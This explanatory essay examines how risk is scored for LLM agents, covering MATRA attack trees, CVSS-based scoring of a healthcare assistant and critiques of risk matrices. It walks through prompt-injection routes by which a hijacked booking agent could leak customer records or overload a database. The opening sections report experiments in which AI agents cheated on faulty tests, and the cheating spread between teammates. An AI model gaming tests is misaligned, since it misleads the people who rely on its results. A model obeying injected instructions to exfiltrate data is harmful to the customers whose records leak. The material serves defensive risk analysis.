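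In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, agents shared a record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

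These rates allow a rough test of the min–max rule. Suppose one agent works first, as in the opening round, and a second agent then reads the result. The first agent cheats 33% of the time, and the second also cheats 33% of the time overall.

| Calculation | Both cheat | At least one cheats |
|---|---|---|
| From the experiment's rates | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Min–max rule | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Independence | 0.11 | 0.55 |

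The min–max rule is nearly exact here, and the calculation that assumes independence is badly wrong. If a harm required two such agents to break the same rule, multiplying their separate rates would understate its probability by a factor of almost three.

A rule for combining ratings cannot correct a rating taken from the wrong conditions. In large teams with an empty record, Vaid found 2 cheats among 314 agents, so a tester might reasonably have rated the cheating step as very unlikely. But in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round, the share of cheaters rose to 30% on the first problem. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. The limits on joint and alternative events still hold, but only for the probabilities that apply when the agents are working together.

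The strength of the effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem given to the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and none involved an outside attacker.

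One of the experiments is relevant to the booking platform, even though the platform has only one agent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The first problem therefore seems to affect the second mostly through the text still in the agent's context. In Van hamme and colleagues' example of customer data theft, the whole attack happens within a single turn, so an instruction that the agent starts following at the beginning is still in its context when it chooses how to send the records. This supports assigning a high probability to the second objective once the attacker has achieved the first. Multiplying two unconditional rates would miss this dependence.

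Van hamme and colleagues have applied MATRA only to a single agent, and they expect that systems of several agents may need extensions to cover harm that passes between agents. Vaid's results suggest that these extensions would have to let the rating of a step change with what other agents have already done. An ordinary attack tree cannot represent this because the ratings at its leaves are fixed.

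### How people judge compound events

People make similar errors without any formula. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets on single events and bets on combinations of them. In one version, described by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the bets were on drawing marbles from bags:

| Bet | True probability | Min–max rule |
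|---|---|---|
| Red seven times in a row, from a bag that is 90% red | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Red once, from a bag that is 50% red | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Red at least once in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 | 0.1 |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, although the third was the most likely to win and the first the least likely. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the probability of a single draw and not adjusting it far enough. The min–max rule doesn't adjust that probability, so it ranks the bets in the same wrong order. Making no adjustment is a mistake for the marbles, because the person put each one back before the next draw, which made the draws independent. It might be partly justified for attack steps, because they may depend on one another.

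Later experiments suggest that people's estimates of combined probabilities often exceed the limit the min rule sets. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students learn the contents of several boxes by watching samples and then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. The estimates were too high by 0.18 on average, and by 0.17 after more practice, although the students had become better at ranking the combinations. About half of the estimates broke the rule that a combination cannot be more likely than either of its parts.

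For most of the students, a weighted average predicted the estimates better than multiplication did:

estimate = β × lower probability + (1 − β) × higher probability

Nilsson and colleagues set β at 0.8. For two boxes with chances of 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.56, while the correct answer is 0.40. With β at 1, the formula becomes the min rule and gives 0.5. The min rule's result is still too high for independent events, but it is closer than the typical student's answer and is never impossible.

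The max rule offers the same protection for alternatives. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone. Their subjects judged likelihood in words or by ranking, much as a security assessor does, and their errors again looked like averaging. An assessor who rated a whole objective by intuition might therefore rate it lower than its easiest route, an error the max rule prevents.

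Some assessors may ask a language model to draft the ratings. Recent models seem to avoid the most basic of these mistakes. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the rule for joint events on between 0% and 10% of the English test items. An estimate can satisfy this rule and still be inaccurate. For five steps at 0.5 each, the rule would allow both 0.49 and 0.03.

The common check of asking whether a min–max score feels right is of limited use, because intuition tends to err in the same direction as the rule, too high for long chains of steps and too low for long lists of routes. A better check is to count the steps and routes and calculate the probability as if they were independent, even from rough estimates, because the errors in that figure come from a different assumption. Simulations and ranges go further by also varying the probabilities.

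## What a control changes in the final score

A control acts on particular attack steps, but the system's owner sees the score at the root. The root stays high as long as any complete attack consists only of steps scored high, so a control lowers the root score only if it lowers the score of at least one step in every such attack. In MATRA's trees, this means lowering every high step under one of the two objectives, because one remaining high step under each is enough for a complete attack.

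### Customer data theft

The theft of customer records (IS6) scores 9 by default. A sandbox without network access blocks only the shell upload. Email and the image address remain open, so the score stays at 9. Van hamme and colleagues lower it to 3 only by closing those routes too.

| Way out for the records | Residual likelihood by default | With the sandbox | With every way out closed |
|---|---|---|---|
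| Shell upload | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Image address in a Telegram reply | High | High | Low |
| Link that the developer must click | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Risk score** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The routes for sending data out depend on which tools the developer enables. OpenClaw's *collection and exfiltration*, a page from the project's threat model, describes web_fetch, which an attacker can use through a planted instruction to send data to their own server. The tool can't reach internal networks but accepts any outside address, so OpenClaw rates the residual risk high. The modelled deployment doesn't list web_fetch among its tools. If the developer enabled it after closing every other route, the score could go back up to 9.

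Blocking an agent's external communication prevents data theft even though attackers can still hijack the model. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, explains this with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent is at risk when it has all three, so removing any one of them breaks the attack.

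MATRA's tree for the theft covers untrusted content and outside communication, but has no objective for access to the data. A database account that showed the agent only the records of the customer who wrote in would prevent the theft of other customers' records. The tree has no step whose rating this control would lower, so the score would stay at 9. If the assessor added "the agent reads other customers' records" as a third objective and rated it low, the score would fall to 3, even if the agent could still send data out by every route.

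### The two database scenarios

For the outage caused by a competitor (IS5), Van hamme and colleagues propose three limits on database queries. A time limit stops long queries, a check before execution rejects queries that would use too many resources, and a connection limit stops the agent from opening too many sessions. With all three in place, the score falls from 9 to 3.

The time limit and the cost check protect against the query that pairs up all the bookings and the one that reads a whole table, but not against many simultaneous sessions, so without the connection limit the score would still be 9. One of the suggested settings for the connection limit, PostgreSQL's max_connections, applies to the whole server, so an agent that used every connection would lock out the website and the payment system. A limit on the agent's own account would avoid this.

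For accidental record corruption (IS8), the read-only database account lowers the score from 6 to 3. Van hamme and colleagues note that the sandbox doesn't help with either database scenario, because the agent needs its database connection to do its job.

The table below shows the effect of each control on its own. The entries for the sandbox, and for each control in the scenario it was designed for, are based on Van hamme and colleagues. The other entries follow from the structure of the trees, and the last row is hypothetical.

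| Control used alone | Data theft (IS6) | Outage (IS5) | Accidental corruption (IS8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Sandbox | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Every way out closed | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| All three query limits | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Read-only database account | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Every injection step lowered to low | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last row shows how a control that worked against all injection routes would lower the scores of all the attack scenarios in the deployment together, because each one requires the attacker to manipulate the model. An owner who looks at one tree at a time can miss this.

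### Closing three of four routes

Suppose an attacker has four routes out, all rated high, and the developer closes three. The score is the highest remaining rating, which is still high, so it doesn't change. Whether closing the three helped depends on how the attacker chooses a route.

Suppose the manipulation works 50% of the time. When it does, each open way out works 40% of the time, independently of the others, and a closed one never works.

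| Routes closed | Attacker tries every route | Attacker knows an open route and uses only that | Attacker picks one of the four blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 39% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The max rule fits the attacker in the middle column, for whom the first three closures make no difference. The malicious customer is probably closer to the first column, because they can tell the agent to try several routes in one email. Against that attacker, closing three routes more than halves the chance of theft. The last closure still helps the most, removing 20 percentage points, while the first removed about 4. It is therefore right for the score to put the most weight on the last closure, but it leaves out the benefit of the first three entirely.

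### Injection defences after the ways out are closed

Once every way out is rated low, the root is low too, however the injection steps are rated. Making the model more resistant to injection then doesn't change the score, which is already 3, the lowest a high-impact scenario can get.

The real risk can still fall substantially. If injections work 80% of the time and a manipulated agent gets the records out 5% of the time, the theft succeeds 4% of the time. Reducing the injection success rate to 8% would lower the theft's success rate to 0.4%.

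The credit each control gets also depends on the order in which the controls are added. If the developer had first found a way to lower every injection step to low, that would have taken the score from 9 to 3, and closing the ways out afterwards would not have lowered it further. An owner who drops the control that left the score unchanged would therefore drop whichever was added second. Keeping both is sensible when a failure of one would be hard to notice, for instance because a new tool has opened another way out.

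### Whether the low ratings follow from MATRA's tables

In MATRA's combination table, a step with high capability fit stays at moderate even when its residual likelihood is low. Whether a control can bring a step down to low therefore depends on the attacker's capability and the skill that the step requires:

| Attacker's capability | Low-skill step | Moderate-skill step | High-skill step |
|---|---|---|---|
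| Low, such as the malicious customer | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Moderate, such as the competitor | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

*Likelihood of a step whose residual likelihood is low.*

The outage scores 3 only if all three query steps require high skill. That is hard to justify for the step that reads a whole table, because the planted instruction can be a plain-English request that the agent turns into a command. If that step takes only moderate skill, then the competitor has high fit, the step's rating stays at moderate, and the limits reduce the score only to 6.

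The data theft score can fall to 3 under a weaker assumption, because the malicious customer has low capability. Every way of getting the data out must take at least moderate skill. If telling an already manipulated agent to email a file takes only low skill, the score falls only to 6. At least one way must also take no more than moderate skill, because this customer's default score is 9, and it would have been 6 if every way took high skill.

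An assessor could defend these skill ratings by arguing that the attacker has to know which tools the agent has or how the database is organised. The ratings need a stated reason, because changing one by a single level can halve the apparent benefit of a control. The accident scenario doesn't have this problem, since its rule doesn't include capability fit.

The bottom row of the table shows that, against a highly capable attacker, no control can lower a step below moderate, so a high-impact scenario can never score below 6. The assessor could avoid this limit by deleting a step that the control makes impossible, just as MATRA allows assessors to delete steps that the architecture rules out. The owner should then know whether the score fell because a step was rated lower or because one was deleted.

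### Looking at the full attack surface

Van hamme and colleagues recommend viewing the full attack surface alongside the easiest path. The full surface shows progress that does not appear in the score. In the data theft, the sandbox reduces the number of ways out with a high residual likelihood from three to two, and closing the rest reduces it to zero.

They give no formula for turning this view into a number, and a simple count depends on how the analyst divides the routes. Splitting the email route into "records in the message" and "records in an attachment" would raise the count but not the min–max score, even though the system had not changed. Counts are therefore safer for comparing one tree before and after a control than for ranking different trees.

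### A healthcare assessment based on CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate whole paths from 1 to 5 in one assessment of a healthcare assistant. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, they score the same assistant step by step by combining attack trees with CVSS. This gives them a finer scale than MATRA's three levels and an explicit way to model controls.

Each attack consists of preconditions and an execution step. For prompt injection, a precondition is a way to reach the channel that carries prompts to the model, such as taking over a clinician's account. The execution step is the injection itself. An attacker needs only one precondition, so the path's score is the lower of the highest precondition score and the execution step's score.

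Each step's score measures how easy it is to exploit. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* defines it as:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

CVSS assigns a fixed weight to each possible value of the four metrics:

| Metric | Values and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (how close the attacker must be) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
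| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A simple attack over the network that needs no account and no help from a user gets the maximum score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If several published flaws resemble a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the values from the one that is easiest to exploit.

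Impact is counted only at the root of the tree. An attacker who reaches any one of the three goals seriously damages either the integrity of medical advice, the confidentiality of records or the availability of the service, so each goal has an impact of 3.60. MATRA multiplies likelihood by impact, whereas CVSS adds exploitability and impact and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. Under CVSS, an attack with the maximum exploitability therefore scores 3.60 + 3.89, which rounds up to 7.5. Even with all four exploitability metrics at the values hardest for an attacker, the score would be 3.8.

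Before any controls, 13 of the 15 branches across the three trees score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks are simple, work over the network and need no account. They consider the scores more useful for comparing controls than for ranking untreated attacks.

### Controls as changes to the metrics

In this method, a control changes one or more metrics of a step. For example, multi-factor authentication changes the privileges required to impersonate a clinician from low to high, which cuts the step's exploitability from 2.84 to 1.23. Adding session tokens that expire quickly also raises the attack's complexity, which cuts exploitability further to 0.71. Alerts and later audits don't change the score, because they don't make an individual attempt harder.

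For prompt injection, the five preconditions change like this:

| Way to reach the prompt channel | Before | Controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | Multi-factor authentication and short-lived tokens | 0.71 |
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to a verified device | 1.62 |
| Misuse one's own account | 2.84 | Narrower permissions | 1.23 |
| Steal a session key | 2.07 | Keys with a narrower scope | 0.90 |
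| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | Stronger encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

The highest score falls from 3.89 to 1.62. If the hospital only ties sessions to devices, the highest score falls to just 2.84, because an attacker can still take over or misuse an account. That one control lowers the highest score because only one precondition scored 3.89. If two had, treating one of them would not have lowered it, as in MATRA.

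Nagaraja and Bahsi compare sets of controls for two attacks on medical advice: prompt injection and an attack on the orchestrator, the component that plans tasks and routes them to tools. They give each control a cost level from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Steps with controls | Prompt injection: exploitability | Score | Cost levels | Orchestrator: exploitability | Score | Cost levels |
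|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Major preconditions | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Both | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

The best place to add controls differs between the two attacks. In the orchestrator attack, controls on the execution step, such as a list of permitted tasks, lower the score as much as controls on all the preconditions. In prompt injection, controls on the execution step (cleaning the text of each prompt, separating instructions from data and filtering suspicious commands) lower the score to 5.9, while controls on every precondition lower it to 5.3.

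Adding human approval of important medical actions to the controls on every prompt-injection precondition leaves the score at 5.3, even though approval has the highest cost level. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it helps an organisation avoid "double-paying", though they still value approval as a safeguard. The score isn't enough to decide whether approval is worth its cost. If a clinician caught most of the harmful recommendations that got past the other controls, approval would greatly reduce the chance of harm.

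The cost levels can't be used to calculate benefit per unit of cost either, because a range describes the individual controls and not their total cost. Treating one precondition of prompt injection has cost level 3. Treating all five has a range of 2–3, even though it includes the same level 3 control and five others.

The metric changes are also assumptions about how well the controls work. Cleaning up text, separating instructions from data and filtering commands each set the complexity of the injection to high. CVSS has no higher value, so using all three lowers the score no more than using one. Attackers who adapt to a filter might find the injection almost as easy as before. In that case, the score would still drop from 3.89 to 2.22, but the actual risk would barely change.

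### The majority-complexity rule

Nagaraja and Bahsi add one rule to min and max. They reason that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the injection easier than one who depends on rare timing. They therefore give the execution step the complexity value that most of the preconditions have, and count a tie as high. A control placed directly on the execution step can still raise its complexity.

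This rule can lower the score when the attacker gains an option. Suppose the only precondition is misusing an ordinary account, which has low complexity and an exploitability of 2.84. The injection also requires an ordinary account and scores 2.84. An analyst then finds another precondition, which depends on rare timing and scores 1.62.

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
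| Scores of the preconditions | 2.84 | 2.84 and 1.62 |
| Easiest precondition | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Complexity given to the injection | Low | High, because of the tie |
| Injection | 2.84 | 1.62 |
| Path exploitability | 2.84 | 1.62 |
| Final score | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The attacker can ignore the new precondition and proceed as before, so the attack is no harder. A more thorough analyst nevertheless reports a lower risk. If the hospital later removed the difficult precondition, the score would rise from 5.3 to 6.5.

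The result also depends on how the analyst draws the tree. If the two preconditions appear in separate attacks, the attack through the ordinary account scores 2.84 and the attack that depends on timing scores 1.62. An OR node above them takes the higher score. Min and max alone would give the same result for both drawings.

The same problem appears in an example that Nagaraja and Bahsi use to explain controls. An injection has two low-complexity preconditions, and a control raises the complexity of one. The resulting tie between low and high makes the injection high-complexity and lowers its exploitability from 2.84 to 1.62, although the injection itself has no control. They argue that a harder foothold usually leaves the attacker in a less favourable position. That may be true of an attacker who uses the hardened precondition, but the other precondition is as easy to meet as before.

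They call the treatment of ties conservative, but higher complexity means lower risk, so the cautious choice would be low complexity. Changing the tie rule would fix both examples but not the underlying problem, because two difficult preconditions could still outweigh an easy one.

The rule can also make a score too high, because it replaces the execution step's own complexity. If a step needs rare timing but most preconditions are simple, the method treats the step as simple too. For a step carried out over the network that needs no account or user action, this raises the exploitability score from 2.22 to 3.89.

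A better rule would score each precondition together with the execution step that follows it, then take the highest score. The execution step would count as high complexity if either it or its precondition had high complexity. Adding another precondition could then raise the highest score but never lower it.

Scoring the pairs separately would not change any result in the table of control sets. With no controls, or with controls on the major preconditions only, both the easiest precondition and the majority have low complexity. When all preconditions have controls, they limit the path more than the injection or the orchestrator attack does. In the remaining sets, the controls on the execution step directly determine that step's complexity. The flaw would matter in a system with one easy precondition and several difficult ones.

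## Multiplying likelihood by impact

After the min–max rule gives the root a likelihood, the assessor multiplies that likelihood by the impact. Van hamme and colleagues number the levels 1, 2 and 3 and give each product a name. Risk analysts use the term "risk matrix" for the resulting table, which turns a likelihood level and an impact level into a risk level.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
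|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3, moderate | 6, high | 9, very high |
| Moderate | 2, low | 4, moderate | 6, high |
| Low | 1, very low | 2, low | 3, moderate |

### Expected loss

The multiplication imitates a calculation from insurance and finance:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the loss

If a booking platform has a 10% chance this year of a data leak that would cost $200,000, its expected loss is $20,000. Each platform would lose either $200,000 or nothing, and $20,000 is the average over many platforms in the same position. It is also roughly the most that a complete defence is worth to the owner per year. Expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000, although a solo developer might survive only the certain loss.

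Expected loss makes sense because both of its inputs can be compared as ratios. A 40% chance is twice a 20% chance, and $200,000 is twice $100,000. But MATRA's definitions don't make a moderate likelihood twice a low one, or a high impact three times a low one.

### Numbers that stand for levels

In MATRA's matrix, a harm with moderate likelihood and moderate impact scores 4. A harm with high likelihood and low impact scores 3, so it ranks lower. If the assessor numbers the levels 1, 2 and 5, which keeps their order, the ranking reverses:

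| Likelihood and impact | Levels numbered 1, 2, 3 | Levels numbered 1, 2, 4 | Levels numbered 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| High and low | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If low, moderate and high are scored as positive numbers a < b < c, a harm with moderate likelihood and moderate impact ranks above one that is low on one measure and high on the other when b² is greater than ac. This happens when the step from low to moderate is proportionally larger than the step from moderate to high. Anyone who numbers the levels 1, 2 and 3 is therefore assuming that the lower step is larger, because it doubles the score while the upper step raises it by half. Min and max avoid this problem because they only select one of the existing levels. But taking the lower of likelihood and impact would not fix the matrix, because the two are measured on different scales.

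The matrix has nine cells, which form 36 pairs. In 27 of these pairs, one cell is at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one, so it gets the higher score whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. In the other nine, one cell has the higher likelihood and the other has the higher impact, so their order depends on the numbers.

Most of the OpenClaw ranking doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, because eight of the nine scenarios have a high impact and so rank by likelihood alone. The exception is poisoning of the agent's long-term memory, which has a moderate impact. If its likelihood is high, it scores 6 and ties with the accidental corruption of booking records. Numbering the impact levels 1, 2 and 5 and keeping the likelihood levels the same would put the corrupted records ahead, by 10 to 6.

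### Scores that cannot fall below 3

The lowest likelihood level counts as 1, so a scenario with a high impact scores at least 1 × 3 = 3. No control can reduce the score below 3, which MATRA classifies as "moderate" risk.

Van hamme and colleagues write that a read-only database account "eliminates the action execution objective entirely" in the record corruption scenario. The harm requires both objectives, so if one is impossible, the probability of the harm and the expected loss are both zero. But the score falls only from 6 to 3. A scenario in which a faulty command still had a small chance of changing the records would also score 3, as would a harmless nuisance that happened almost every day.

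The floor also hides the size of an improvement. If closing the ways out of the booking platform cuts the chance of data theft from 80% to 0.08%, the expected loss falls by a factor of 1,000, but the score only falls from 9 to 3. An owner who treats the scores as measured amounts would conclude that a third of the risk remains.

An assessor could add a likelihood level called "impossible" and score it 0. Likelihood times impact would then be 0 however bad the outcome, which is correct if the attack route no longer exists but dangerous if it only looks closed. For example, an agent with a read-only database account could still change the data if it found a second password in its workspace that allowed writes. It is safer to list eliminated scenarios separately, with the reason each is considered impossible, so that a reviewer can check whether the reason still holds.

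### A ranking error with stated cut-offs

Precise definitions of the levels do not prevent errors. Suppose an owner adopts these cut-offs, which are invented for illustration:

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 20% | Below $10,000 |
| Moderate | 20% to below 80% | $10,000 to below $100,000 |
| High | 80% or more | $100,000 or more |

A 19% chance of losing $1 million has a low likelihood and a high impact, so it scores 3. A 21% chance of losing $11,000 is moderate on both scales, so it scores 4. Even with exact figures, the matrix ranks the second risk higher, although the first has an expected loss 82 times as large ($190,000 compared with $2,310).

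Changing the numbers can correct the order of this pair but reverse the order of another. With the impact levels numbered 1, 10 and 100, the million-dollar risk scores 100 and the other scores 20, which is the right order. But a 19% chance of losing $100,000 also scores 100, and a 79% chance of losing $99,000 scores 20. Their expected losses are $19,000 and $78,210, so the new numbering ranks them in the wrong order, although the original numbering ranked them correctly.

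Small changes near a cut-off can also change the score a lot. A 19% chance of losing $99,000 scores 2 (low risk), while a 20% chance of losing $100,000 scores 6 (high risk). The score triples, although the expected loss rises by only about 6%.

### What Cox proved

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines how closely risk matrices can match a ranking by numerical risk. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

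Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs, defines risk as probability times impact, each ranging from 0 to 1. Its basic comparison of two hazards assumes that every value is equally likely and that probability and impact are independent. Two hazards in the same cell of the matrix are then indistinguishable, and a guess about which poses the larger risk is right half the time.

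The same assumptions give a rough measure of MATRA's matrix. If each level covers a third of its scale, each score is compatible with a wide range of true products:

| MATRA score | Smallest possible product | Largest possible product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 1 |

A hazard that scores 9 is always a larger risk than one that scores 4 or less, but a hazard that scores 6 may be a smaller risk than one that scores 3. In 32% of random pairs, the two hazards fall into cells whose ranges of risk don't overlap. This is better than Cox's figure, partly because MATRA keeps six different scores where many matrices have three colours. If both hazards have a high impact, as in most of the OpenClaw scenarios, the ranges are separate only when one hazard scores 9 and the other scores 3, and the share falls to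 22%.

Cox also asked what a matrix with three colours would need in order to be consistent. As Eight to Late explains, he set three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small increase in likelihood and impact cannot turn green into red without passing through yellow.
- Cells containing risks of the same size have the same colour, as far as a grid allows.

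The third condition cannot hold exactly, because the edges of cells are horizontal and vertical, while lines of equal risk are curves that slope downwards as probability falls with rising impact. Cox therefore applied it strictly only to red and green. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix then meets the conditions. Cells with low likelihood or low impact are green, the cell with high likelihood and high impact is red, and the other three are yellow.

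MATRA has five risk names instead of three colours, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the matrix allows the kind of jump that the second condition forbids. In the example with cut-offs, a slight increase in both inputs took the risk from low to high, skipping moderate. The two approaches also differ on unlikely disasters, which are green in Cox's colouring and moderate in MATRA. Cox's version avoids the false alarm about an eliminated attack, but an owner facing a 19% chance of losing $1 million would not want that risk coloured green. The loss is far above the $100,000 cut-off for high impact, whereas in Cox's setting no impact can exceed 1.

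Practitioners often ignore these conditions. A review in JPT, a petroleum technology magazine, examined published matrices from the oil industry and found that most had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### When likely harms are small

Cox's harshest phrase, "worse than useless", applies to matrices used on hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more likely hazards tend to do less damage. The invented cut-offs can show why:

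| Hazard | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 19% chance of losing $1 million | $190,000 | 3 |
| 15% chance of losing $500,000 | $75,000 | 3 |
| 30% chance of losing $20,000 | $6,000 | 4 |
| 21% chance of losing $11,000 | $2,310 | 4 |

Pairing each of the first two hazards with each of the last two gives four comparisons. The matrix gets all four wrong, while random guessing would get two right on average.

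Eight to Late describes this pattern as common, because many organisations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones. An AI agent that makes minor booking errors every week and could one day leak the whole database would fit it. The published OpenClaw scenarios mostly do not, because nearly all of them have the same impact level. The result is therefore a reason for caution when adding everyday nuisances to the list, not evidence that the existing ranking is worse than chance.

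Cox also concluded that owners cannot rely on risk categories to direct money to the best controls. Suppose a harm would cost the platform $99,000. One control reduces its likelihood from 79% to 21%, which cuts the expected loss by $57,420 but leaves the score at 4. A second control, applied later, reduces the likelihood from 21% to 19%, which cuts the expected loss by only $1,980 but halves the score to 2. An owner who chose controls by how much they lower the score would fund the second and not the first.

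### Adding levels instead of multiplying them

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, covering every stage from choosing the factors to making the decision. Some concern the people who supply the ratings, who may avoid the ends of a scale or change their answers from day to day. Others concern the arithmetic. Krisper argues that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "low", and that replacing them with 3 and 1 does not make the multiplication meaningful.

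In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. Impact and frequency are each rated on a four-level scale. The car has a medium impact (2) and a high frequency (3), for a score of 6. The plane has a very high impact (4) and a low frequency (1), for a score of 4. The car scores higher even though the plane leaks more oil, 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's yearly leak at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the difference is larger than Krisper states.

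The impact scale in this example has cut-offs at 0.1, 1 and 10 litres, each ten times the last. On scales like this, multiplying level numbers is the wrong imitation of expected loss. If each level stands for k times the previous one on both scales, then a likelihood at level i and an impact at level j combine as:

kⁱ × kʲ = kⁱ⁺ʲ

The size of the risk therefore depends on the sum of the levels. The car's levels and the plane's both add up to 5, so they tie. A tie is still wrong, because the frequency steps are uneven and the levels are broad, but it is closer than the 6 and 4 that come from multiplying the levels. In MATRA's matrix, a moderate-moderate pair and a low-high pair would also tie, each with a sum of 4.

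Multiplying level numbers on such scales creates a consistent bias towards middling risks over rare disasters and frequent nuisances, because among pairs with the same sum, the product is largest when the two levels are equal. Krisper notes that car makers' hazard analysis adds its ranks, which represent logarithmic scales. Adding fits MATRA only if each of its levels is also the same multiple of the one below, and Van hamme and colleagues do not define the levels that way.

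### The case for keeping the matrix

Julian Talbot (2018), in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?*, defends risk matrices mainly as an aid to discussion. He says they keep a risk workshop on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent and direct decision makers to the highest risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a later reply to the critics, Talbot agrees with most of their findings but objects to their scope. He argues that studying a poorly defined matrix without the inputs that practitioners use is like testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which does not reflect how people take the drug.

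The reply is somewhat persuasive against the figure of less than 10%, which depends on hazards being spread evenly over the whole matrix. Real assessments may contain many pairs in which one risk is plainly worse on both scales. But better inputs do not eliminate the ranking errors. In the example with the million-dollar loss, the score was wrong even though the cut-offs were explicit and the inputs exact.

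Krisper also doubts the benefits, noting that there is little evidence that matrices improve decisions and that people may mistake the satisfaction of discussing risks for progress. Testing whether matrices help is slow, because years can pass between an assessment and the event. Weather forecasters, however, soon learn whether a predicted storm arrived. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology try to repair the matrix for hazard warnings. They identify perverse warnings and the lack of objective checks as problems, and propose a framework that lets forecasters evaluate warnings consistently.

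### How people read risk matrices

A matrix can also fail because its readers misunderstand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which local measure had reduced a likelihood the most. Each likelihood level represented a range about five times higher than the one before, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

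In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.60 questions right on average. Those who read the same information in a short paragraph got 7.21, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right got 7.75, a statistically significant improvement over the text group.

The second experiment changed the labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each level was five times the previous one.

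| Labels on the scales | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7.61 |
| 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | 10.39 |

The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that participants could answer directly from the new labels. People evidently treat the numbers as quantities, even when the instructions explain what they mean, so a reader of MATRA's scores will probably read a 9 as three times a 3. Larger labels would help only if the proportions between levels were known, because otherwise they would imply a precision nobody has established.

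Participants also preferred reducing impact to reducing likelihood when both options cost the same. The preference was small, averaging 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to 1 (always impact), and the design of the matrix did not affect it. Most participants were members of the public comparing one or two risks, so the results may not apply to security specialists with long lists of risks. In the second experiment, people who saw either type of matrix did score higher than those who read text when the total included basic comprehension questions.

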